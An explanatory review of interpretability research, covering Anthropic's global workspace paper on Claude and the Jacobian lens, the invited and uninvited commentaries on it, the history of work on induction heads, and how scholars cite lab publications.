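People are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. They can describe a face they see, but not how they recognised it. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, attributes this difference to how widely the brain shares information. Specialised processors for functions such as vision, language and movement work in parallel without awareness. When information enters a shared workspace, all of them can use it, and the person can talk about it, reason with it and act on it.

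Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this idea into a theory about neurons. They predict that entry to the workspace is all or nothing. If a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness, brain activity jumps after about a quarter of a second into a sustained state across many regions, which they call ignition. A slightly weaker stimulus causes only a local response that soon dies away. They also predict that the workspace holds very little at once, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice somebody dressed as a gorilla.

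Philosophers call this availability for reasoning, action and speech "access consciousness". They distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if it feels like something to be that being. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found something like access consciousness in Claude, but leave open whether Claude also has phenomenal consciousness.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector by a fixed matrix *W*. An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies the activations at an earlier layer by the same matrix, as if the model had to answer at once. This works poorly in early layers, because the layers in between would still have transformed the activations. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what those remaining layers do on average:

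J = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here *h(t)* is the activation vector for token *t* at the layer under study, and *z(t′)* is the final activation vector for the same token or a later one. The researchers compute the lens in four steps:

1. They run the model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. They calculate how a tiny change in each number of *h(t)* would change each number of *z(t′)*. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix.
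3. They average the matrices over all pairs of tokens and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix *J* for the layer.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by *J* and then by *W*, and sort the words by score. (The "norm" step rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities.)

As an invented example, suppose activations contain only two numbers, and *W* uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". For an activation of (1, 3) in a middle layer, the logit lens would read "eight". But suppose the later layers swap the two numbers' roles. In one prompt, the second number adds to the score for "spider" with a factor of 1.2, and the first to the score for "eight" with a factor of 0.9. In another prompt, the factors are 0.8 and 0.1. The J-lens uses the average factors, 1 and 0.5, so it scores "spider" at 1 ×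 3 = 3 and "eight" at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and reads "spider".

The averaging weakens effects that depend on a particular context and keeps the model's general dispositions. Another earlier method, the tuned lens, fits a map that predicts the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to show the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

The J-lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more words than dimensions, so combining these directions could produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations they can build by adding a few J-lens directions (usually no more than 25) in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such combination, and it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

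### The main experiments

Most of the experiments swap one concept for another. The researchers measure how much of each of two J-lens directions an activation contains, then exchange the amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

In one test, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Another used questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the animal that spins webs. To find out whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers also made concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens, and split each into its J-space part and the rest.

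| What the swap should change | Swap of J-lens directions | Swap of the J-space part of concept vectors | Swap of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item that Claude names (new item in its top five candidates) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| The answer to a two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The J-space part produced most of the effect, although it made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the vectors' variance in the first test and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The rest of the vector had a 28 per cent success rate on two-step questions, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also prevented it from changing the J-space at later layers. On a separate set of 50 two-step questions, swapping J-lens directions worked for 54 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

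A workspace should make the same information available for many purposes. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with other countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as it should in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

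The theory also predicts that automatic tasks don't need the workspace. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it detected a French sentence they had inserted. The pattern held across eight passages.

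Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

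Some of the J-space's advantage comes from the method itself. The lens selects directions because they affect the model's output, so they should change its answers more than other directions of the same size. The results for automatic tasks are harder to explain this way. A direction that makes Claude more likely to output "French" won't necessarily change its choice of author too.

### The invited reviewers

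Anthropic collected the three assessments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache wrote the first. The second was by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI. All but Shiller were at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit he was about to join. The third was by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team had turned away from sparse autoencoders in 2025.

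All three commentaries were favourable. Dehaene and Naccache called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", the Eleos group called it highly significant, and Nanda called the paper fantastic. Dehaene and Naccache know the theory better than almost anyone, but they helped create it, and finding a workspace in Claude makes it look more useful. Dehaene disclosed that he had used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary. The Eleos group had called for this kind of research since 2023. Nanda works for Google, a competitor, but wanted to use the lens on its Gemini models.

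### What changed after Dehaene and Naccache read the draft

In the copy of their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* on their laboratory's site, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic's paper was still evolving during their exchanges with Jack Lindsey, "partly in response to our queries". They marked every passage about findings that came after their first draft, so readers can see their original objection and Anthropic's answer side by side. This is rare even in journals that publish reviews.

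Their main objection was that Anthropic had not shown ignition. They suggested presenting a model with images of varying contrast, to see whether J-space content switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually. Anthropic's added test used text instead. Each token enters the model as a vector called an embedding, and the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two, (1 − α)·B + α·A. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At every layer, they measured how far the activation *h* had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

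share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in line with α, so a mixture with 30 per cent of A gave a share of about 0.3. From just over a third of the way through the network, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. When the mixture was most ambiguous, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

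This looks like ignition, but in the human experiments, a person who sees the same faint stimulus many times notices it on some trials and misses it on others. A language model computes the same activations every time it processes the same input, so the two outcomes here came from different sentences. The sharp choice is real but not specific to the J-space, because the rest of the activation also settled on one country, only a little later and less sharply than the J-space part.

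Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the J-space seemed too large. The researchers had counted about 25 active J-lens directions at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. In the added tests, Claude read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted how many of them appeared among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared across all the workspace layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared once Claude had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. The lens was evidently showing the category rather than a memory of each word. When the list switched to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

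The commentary describes other experiments that came after the first draft:

- **Two tasks at once.** Claude copied a sentence while thinking about a concept and solving an arithmetic problem. The two seldom appeared in the lens at the same token (9 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent in a control). The answer to the problem appeared somewhere in the response in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when Claude had only the problem to think about.
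- **Avoiding a word.** Claude read a sentence that hinted at France and had to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers made it say "France" about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. Removing the direction from the late layers made it less likely to say "France" in either case.
- **Bridging a gap.** In some sequences, the first word determined the last one. Preliminary results suggested that Claude needed the J-space to predict the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent.

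Dehaene and Naccache accepted that the tests pointed to a system with limited capacity, but said it was unclear whether its limits resemble those of people. They still saw large differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace sustains itself through loops between regions, while information passes through Claude's layers in only one direction. They thought the number of layers, and the fact that Claude reads back its own output, might partly make up for this. Claude also has no body and forms no lasting memories of a conversation. They listed tests Anthropic could still run, including one doctors use to look for consciousness in patients who cannot respond. It checks whether the brain detects a break in a pattern that spans a whole sequence of sounds, not just a change from one sound to the next.

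### Where the Eleos group withheld agreement

Butlin and colleagues were the most precise about what the evidence supports. They split the claim of a workspace into three, each stronger than the one before:

| Claim | What it requires | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning | Strong support |
| Privileged stream | These representations form one system, with shared ways in and out | Some signs, but not convinced |
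| Workspace as in the theory | The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them | Not shown, and perhaps not to be expected in a language model |

Whether the representations form a set or a stream depends on how they work. If one mechanism made concepts available for arithmetic and another did so for creative writing, Claude would have a privileged set but no common workspace. J-lens directions influence many later parts of the network, but that doesn't settle the question. The lens is designed to find influential directions, so the directions it finds could have little in common besides their influence.

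The paper's best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that copied J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully. When they switched these heads off, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues said this was the right kind of evidence but inconclusive, because the heads' scores are averages and a head could score well by copying only a fragment of the J-space. They also pointed out that nobody yet knows how information gets into the J-space.

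The Eleos group did not object to the term "global workspace". They considered the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research so far, but remained highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. It may require a biological brain, or some feature of human minds that is missing from the theory because all people share it. Dehaene and Naccache, by contrast, expect the question of phenomenal consciousness to dissolve once science has explained how the brain processes conscious information. Reviewers can therefore accept the same findings about Claude's activations and draw different conclusions about consciousness.

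### Neel Nanda's replication

Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, judged four claims separately:

- **Scientific.** A "cognitive space" inside the model stores some of the intermediate results of its reasoning. Nanda was persuaded and considered this by far the most interesting claim.
- **Methodological.** The logit lens and the J-lens both find this space, and the J-lens is better. Nanda was persuaded here too.
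- **Pragmatic.** The J-lens is useful in practice, for example when auditors investigate why a model misbehaved. Nanda was somewhat persuaded, and expected the lens to suggest explanations rather than confirm them, with many false positives.
- **Philosophical.** The space is analogous to a global workspace. Nanda did not feel qualified to judge this and found it the least interesting claim.

The last of these is the claim in the paper's title. The reviewer who knew most about language models did not say whether it was correct, and the reviewers who knew most about consciousness did not test the method themselves.

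Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, so the review could include a replication. Nanda and two mentees from a research training programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, a public text collection. Anthropic had used a thousand prompts but found that ten worked almost as well. Nanda's team left out the first four tokens of each prompt because their activations were unusually large. They measured effects up to the second-to-last layer, as Anthropic does by default for Sonnet 4.5.

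| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Finding and changing hidden steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counted it as a success after reading examples |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Changing the item that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Division of the layers into blocks | Somewhat similar, but "less clean" |
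| Two-step factual questions | Weak effect, and swapping the final answer always worked better |
| Planning rhymes in poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda's summary was that the core claims had replicated. The table supports this for the claim that readable concepts exist and influence the output, but much less for the claim that the model reasons with them. Nanda had been especially impressed by Anthropic's experiments on two-step questions, poetry and arithmetic. In Claude, for example, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning". When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens at successively later layers. Experiments of these kinds gave weak results or failed on Qwen.

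In two-step questions, swapping France for another country could change the capital without any intermediate step if the direction for "France" already contains some of the direction for "Paris". Anthropic had tested for this in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, as it should if the model works out the country first. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so overlap between the directions could still explain the result. Nanda suspected that the questions Qwen could handle were too easy, with pairs as closely related as France and Paris. For poetry and arithmetic, Nanda blamed either mistakes in the replication or the weaker model. These explanations are plausible but untested, so the strongest evidence for reasoning in the J-space still comes from Anthropic's experiments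 on its own models.

The team also reported a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences. When the researchers steered against them, the model more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. The results, which Nanda called preliminary, suggest that the lens can reveal what a model is trying to do, as well as which facts it represents, if its vocabulary has a token for it.

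### Uninvited criticism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who was not among the invited reviewers, was much harsher. Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, argues that the method assumes what it is supposed to show. Scientists usually test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what people report. If the theory defines conscious information as information that people can report, its predictions will always match the reports, and no experiment can refute it. The J-lens measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to say something, so Hoel considers a workspace built from it little more than reportability with a different name.

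Hoel supports this by citing the paper's remark that the logit lens, a more direct measure of what the model would output, captures much of the same structure. Hoel also offers modest readings of the other results. Ignition may only mean that the model has settled on an interpretation of an ambiguous prompt, and broadcast that later layers make more use of information that is easy to report.

The argument is strong against using the J-space to detect consciousness, since the J-space could not identify a conscious state that the model is unable to put into words. It is weaker against the paper's claims about reasoning. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning, but a model could easily use one set of directions to name a spider and another to work out how many legs it has. The experiments could have revealed such a separation, but in Claude they mostly did not. Butlin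 and colleagues likewise thought that nobody could have predicted all these effects from the definition of the lens. Hoel accepts that reportable information may be useful for multi-step reasoning, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call this a global workspace.

Other researchers criticised the name too. Ravid Shwartz Ziv objected to the paper's framing, and Aran Nayebi thought the match with the theory was too broad. A reader of Hoel's essay who works on AI added that any network that reasons in steps would benefit from storing intermediate results in a form that many of its parts can read, so the comparison with the brain adds no predictions. Nanda, however, thought the comparison had led to some useful predictions, but warned against reading too much into explanations that come after the results.

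Hoel's most testable objection is to the division of Claude's layers into three groups. Gurnee and colleagues describe "sensory" early layers, a "workspace" in the middle and "motor" layers that prepare the next word. They based this partly on centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two layers match in which words have similar J-lens directions. The value is high if, for example, "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "France" in both layers. In Sonnet 4.5, a chart of these values for every pair of layers shows three distinct blocks. Hoel considers the chart one of the most important parts of the paper, because the researchers calculate the lens separately for each layer and nothing in the method forces neighbouring layers to match. But someone at the AI company Prime Intellect had run a similar analysis on many open models, apparently with Anthropic's code, and Hoel saw no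 sharp division into three in the results. Hoel called these results early and was careful not to rely on them.

Nanda's results, which Anthropic published with the paper, suggest the same thing. In Qwen, the workspace layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands, making four or five in the whole network. Nanda treated this as a detail that might differ between models, while Hoel saw it as possible evidence against the workspace. The paper acknowledges that the change is more gradual in some models, and that showing only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is. The charts use 25 evenly spaced layers, and a change spread over several layers can look like a single step if the chart skips most of them.

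Some evidence for where the workspace starts in Sonnet 4.5 does not depend on the lens. In the mixed-countries experiment, the full activations began to settle on one country at about the layer where the middle block starts. The evidence for where the workspace ends is weaker. The authors call their judgement about it "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled way to tell workspace content from motor content. A workspace with blurred edges could still do what the theory describes, but the neat three-part diagram should not count as a general fact about language models.

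### Later work on the lens

Researchers have since studied the J-lens on models whose internals they can inspect. Nanda's team also tried it on a version of Qwen with 397 billion parameters. This took about an hour on eight powerful chips, using four prompts. The results seemed reasonable, but the team did not check them closely. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* demonstrates the lens on a small example and concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

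*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, an August 2026 preprint, examines which pairs of tokens contribute most to the average Jacobian. Most of the effect comes from tokens that influence the output at their own position, and from a few tokens that strongly affect, or are strongly affected by, many others. The preprint treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes building the lens only from the pairs with the largest effects. It also tries to separate the two sources, for example by leaving out each token's effect on its own position to keep only the longer-lasting concepts.

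*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026) explains that the lens's averaging favours directions whose effects are steady over time and across contexts. If a change in an activation makes a word more likely now but less likely three tokens later, the two effects cancel out in the average, but they add up if the change makes the word more likely at every later position. On several open models, J-lens directions had steadier effects than random ones and generally did better than directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. In one Qwen model, however, principal component analysis matched the lens after the first five directions.

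This helps explain why the lens works and supports it better than a few striking examples could. It also bears on Hoel's complaint about circularity, because a method that selects directions with lasting effects on the output will tend to find concepts that look persistent and widely useful, and Anthropic also cited those properties as signs of a workspace.

### How the procedure differs from peer review

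Anthropic's procedure included some of the useful parts of peer review, but left every decision to the company.

| | Commentary on the workspace paper | Peer review at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | Anthropic | The conference |
| Do they know who wrote the paper? | Yes, and some worked with the authors on new tests | They are not supposed to |
| Can they block publication? | No | They can keep the paper out of the conference, but not off the internet |
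| Can they obtain changes? | Yes, if Anthropic agrees | Yes, and the area chair can make acceptance depend on the authors' answers |
| Is disagreement public? | Yes, in signed essays published with the paper | Yes for accepted papers, but without the reviewers' names |
| How long does it take? | About six weeks from the first exchanges with Dehaene and Naccache | Usually several months |

Unlike most conference reviewers, the invited reviewers could ask for new experiments on a closed model and see the results within weeks, and Nanda had time to rebuild the method and test it. Their signed essays also give readers far more detail than a set of scores. Dehaene, Naccache and Nanda also posted their texts on other sites, so Anthropic could not have quietly removed an awkward passage.

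The selection of commentators is harder to judge from outside. The paper thanks 23 outside readers for comments on earlier versions, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Harvey Lederman, who had challenged Anthropic's account of introspection. Seven of them wrote the published commentaries. The paper does not include comments from the other 16, who may have raised objections that Anthropic answered or ignored. Readers also don't know whether the company invited anyone who refused.

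The field is also small enough that critics can become co-authors. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the ICML study that found little benefit in sparse autoencoders, is a co-author of the workspace paper, and Josh Engels, who worked on the same study, is one of the outside readers it thanks. The workspace authors decided for themselves whether they had answered their reviewers, whereas at a conference an area chair with no stake in the paper would have decided. They published it with "Global Workspace" in the title, although the ignition test was still open to doubt and the workspace's late boundary was undefined.

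## When do academics adopt, revise or ignore this work?

Most academics who respond to a lab's findings do so uninvited. They cite an article, build on it or test it on open models, while other academics never read it. Researchers in and around the labs have been just as selective about academic work, and this caused open resentment for several years.

### Two research communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the resentment to a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were already studying the insides of neural networks in 2016. They probed activations for grammatical information, examined single neurons and tracked which words a model attended to. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at NLP conferences.

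Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models and first used it publicly in 2020. Most people who tried to explain those models used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an answer, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from that work. Studying circuits was new in computer vision, but when the work moved to language models in 2021, it entered a field where NLP researchers had pursued similar goals with similar methods for about five years.

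The people this work attracted formed their own community. Many came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, because they feared AI could threaten humanity's survival and hoped understanding it would help. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know these discussions existed.

When the newer community started publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe also give an example of misplaced credit involving activation patching, a technique that replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run to see what changes.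 Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited the technique to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Researchers who ignore earlier work can also repeat its mistakes. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and had begun to design control tasks. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found a similar weakness in the standard scores for sparse autoencoders. Interpretability researchers had not entirely ignored the problem, since Anthropic had used a randomised network as a control in 2023.

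Some of the neglect may have happened simply because the work was old. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability has influenced NLP, cites evidence that most references in NLP papers are to work from the previous five years. A newcomer in 2023 who followed this pattern would have missed much of the early probing research.

By 2024 many NLP researchers were calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons for this: students wanted to work on the topic, charities had granted millions of dollars for it, and the newer community accounted for much of the field's growth. The label became vague as a result, and could mean research that identifies causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, work by members of the newer community, or interpretability in general. A paper labelled mechanistic may therefore contain no causal test.

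Much of the evidence for this history comes from posts on X, which document the complaints well but not how often papers left out relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with advances, including the discovery of induction heads, which excited NLP researchers because it explained how pairs of attention heads work together.

The division has since become less sharp. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that the scattered communities have increasingly converged under the "mechanistic" label. Saphra is a co-author, as is Belinda Li, who lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations. The survey traces the field back to 1980s work on neural networks, and sparse autoencoders to 1990s research on sparse coding. It also returns to a strict definition that requires a mechanistic study to examine a model's internals and use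 interventions to support causal claims.

### Induction heads: the original finding

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", for example, it will probably write "maison". In March 2022, Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In this paper, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that one simple mechanism might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

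The mechanism needs two attention heads (the parts that copy information between tokens) in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Quill smiled Ada" and each word is one token.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | – |
| 2 | Quill | "comes after Ada" |
| 3 | smiled | "comes after Quill" |
| 4 | Ada | "comes after smiled" |

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, adds information about each token's predecessor. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Ada", with this information and finds the match at position 2. It then copies the token there, which makes "Quill" a more likely next word. In general, the pair makes [B] more likely after [A][B] … [A], whatever A and B are. This usually helps, but in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice, the models became worse at predicting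 "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text when it has read more of it. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the loss is −ln *p*, and the measure is:

in-context learning = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token)

Early in training, this difference was below 0.15. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the trained models typically gave the correct token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the abrupt rise.

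The team studied 34 models. The one-layer models, which cannot combine heads from different layers, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. But when the team changed the design so that a single head could also use information about the preceding token, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too. The most direct evidence came from removing heads in small models without MLP layers, where almost all of the measured in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

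The researchers had not removed heads from their full-scale models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for the smallest models, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. They warned that other mechanisms could have formed at the same time as induction heads. They also explained that most people used "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples (few-shot learning), whereas the team had measured better prediction later in a text.

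### Induction heads: the academic tests

Academics widely adopted the finding about induction heads. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) described them as circuits "believed to be critical" for in-context learning. At ETH Zürich, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues built a mathematical theory on the finding in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They showed that, for a simplified transformer and task, the time needed to develop an induction head grows with the square of the input length.

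In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova of the University of Amsterdam tested few-shot learning directly in two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find induction heads, they gave the models a random sequence of 50 tokens repeated four times and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came after earlier occurrences of the current token. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent of heads with average values. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

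One task gave the model ten labelled sequences of letters and another to label. Sequences that repeated a pair of letters, such as "X H X H", were labelled "Foo", and random ones were labelled "Bar". Guessing would be right half the time.

| Heads changed | Llama-3-8B accuracy | InternLM2-20B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| 1% at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| 1% with the highest induction scores | 59.7% | 73.4% |
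| 3% at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| 3% with the highest induction scores | 51.5% | 72.5% |

This is a large effect, because 1 per cent of Llama's heads is only about ten heads. Results on ordinary language tasks were similar but less uniform. In telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing that many induction heads cut Llama's benefit from the examples by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. In detecting hate speech, however, induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

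Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are fundamental to in-context learning, but acknowledged that their experiment could not rule out other mechanisms. Two other groups had already found a candidate mechanism, in which certain heads produce a "function vector", a compact code for the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector to the activations can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

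In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt of UC Berkeley compared the two kinds of head. They used 45 language tasks, of which they kept 19 for the final test, and 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the model couldn't learn the task from them. They then inserted a head's average output from correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

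In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of induction heads and the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads did not overlap. But a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so an experiment that removes many induction heads will remove some function-vector heads too.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without accounting for their overlap with function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as in the Amsterdam study. When they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely.

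Most of the conflict with the 2022 paper came from the choice of measure. On Anthropic's measure, which compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. So the original result largely held for what Anthropic had measured, but the popular version, that induction heads drive few-shot learning, did not. Anthropic was partly responsible for the popular version. It distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning in the paper, but also wrote that they correlate on average and included few-shot examples in its case for a general mechanism.

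Yin and Steinhardt also suggested how both accounts could be partly right. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none had changed in the other direction. The researchers conjecture that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it.

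Their study does not fully overturn Crosbie and Shutova's results. It used different models and did not test letter patterns, where copying the label of a similar example might work well. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked only the attention pattern typical of induction, leaving the heads otherwise intact, and accuracy still fell sharply. But a head that does both jobs might need the same attention pattern for both.

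Later work has made the picture more detailed:

- Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found separate heads that copy whole words by meaning. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.
- *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two small models fell to chance on artificial sequences without their induction heads. Removing random heads made little difference.
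- *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested the removal of just the strongest induction head. This clearly reduced copying in three small models but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer mattered at least as much.
- *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning in all of them, but the unusual designs relied more on induction heads than the ordinary ones did.

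*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still gives the simple account of induction heads, calling their discovery a "landmark" and linking their appearance to a sharp increase in in-context learning.

Academics could adopt and correct Anthropic's 2022 finding about induction heads because it was easy to test. Anthropic had defined an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens, so anyone could look for one in an open model, and the claim covered transformers in general rather than Claude. Even so, more than two years passed before Crosbie and Shutova ran what they believed was the first direct test of the heads' role in few-shot learning. By then, people were repeating the finding without much of the original paper's caution.

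### How scholars cite unreviewed work

The survey by Barez and colleagues now uses colour to show which of its sources have passed peer review. Citations of books and peer-reviewed papers are orange, while those of preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts are green. Barez and colleagues write that work cited in green is not necessarily worse and may have gone through substantial review inside a leading organisation, but they ask readers to treat it with caution and check whether it has since been published.

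This color coding takes little effort and keeps readers from mistaking a famous web article for a journal paper, but it doesn't measure the quality of a particular experiment. It marks Anthropic's 2023 article on sparse autoencoders green and the ICLR paper by Cunningham's group orange, although their evidence was about equally strong.

Ordinary reference lists are less clear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the source of two Anthropic articles, where a journal's name would normally go. *SemRF* (2026) lists Anthropic's 2021 article on transformer circuits twice, once with volume, issue and page numbers. A reader who didn't know the site could easily mistake it for a journal.

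Such errors also make citation counts unreliable. A database may treat two entries for the same work as different works, or fail to index a web page. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 2024 article by Templeton and colleagues, got an arXiv record only on 28 May 2026, so its citations may now be split between two versions. A ranking of Anthropic's releases by total citations would partly reflect how well the database had merged its records.

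In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe named 11 follow-ups to Anthropic's October 2023 article on sparse autoencoders. At least five came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and one was a post on X. The article quickly had a large effect, but much of the early response came from AI labs rather than universities.

Scholars sometimes cite even labs' informal notes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cites an item from Anthropic's May 2023 Circuits Update about how attention heads might share several tasks, and a forum post about a head that seemed to do so. The Anthropic item was still useful three years later. Reference lists don't show how many other notes researchers read and rejected, or never saw.

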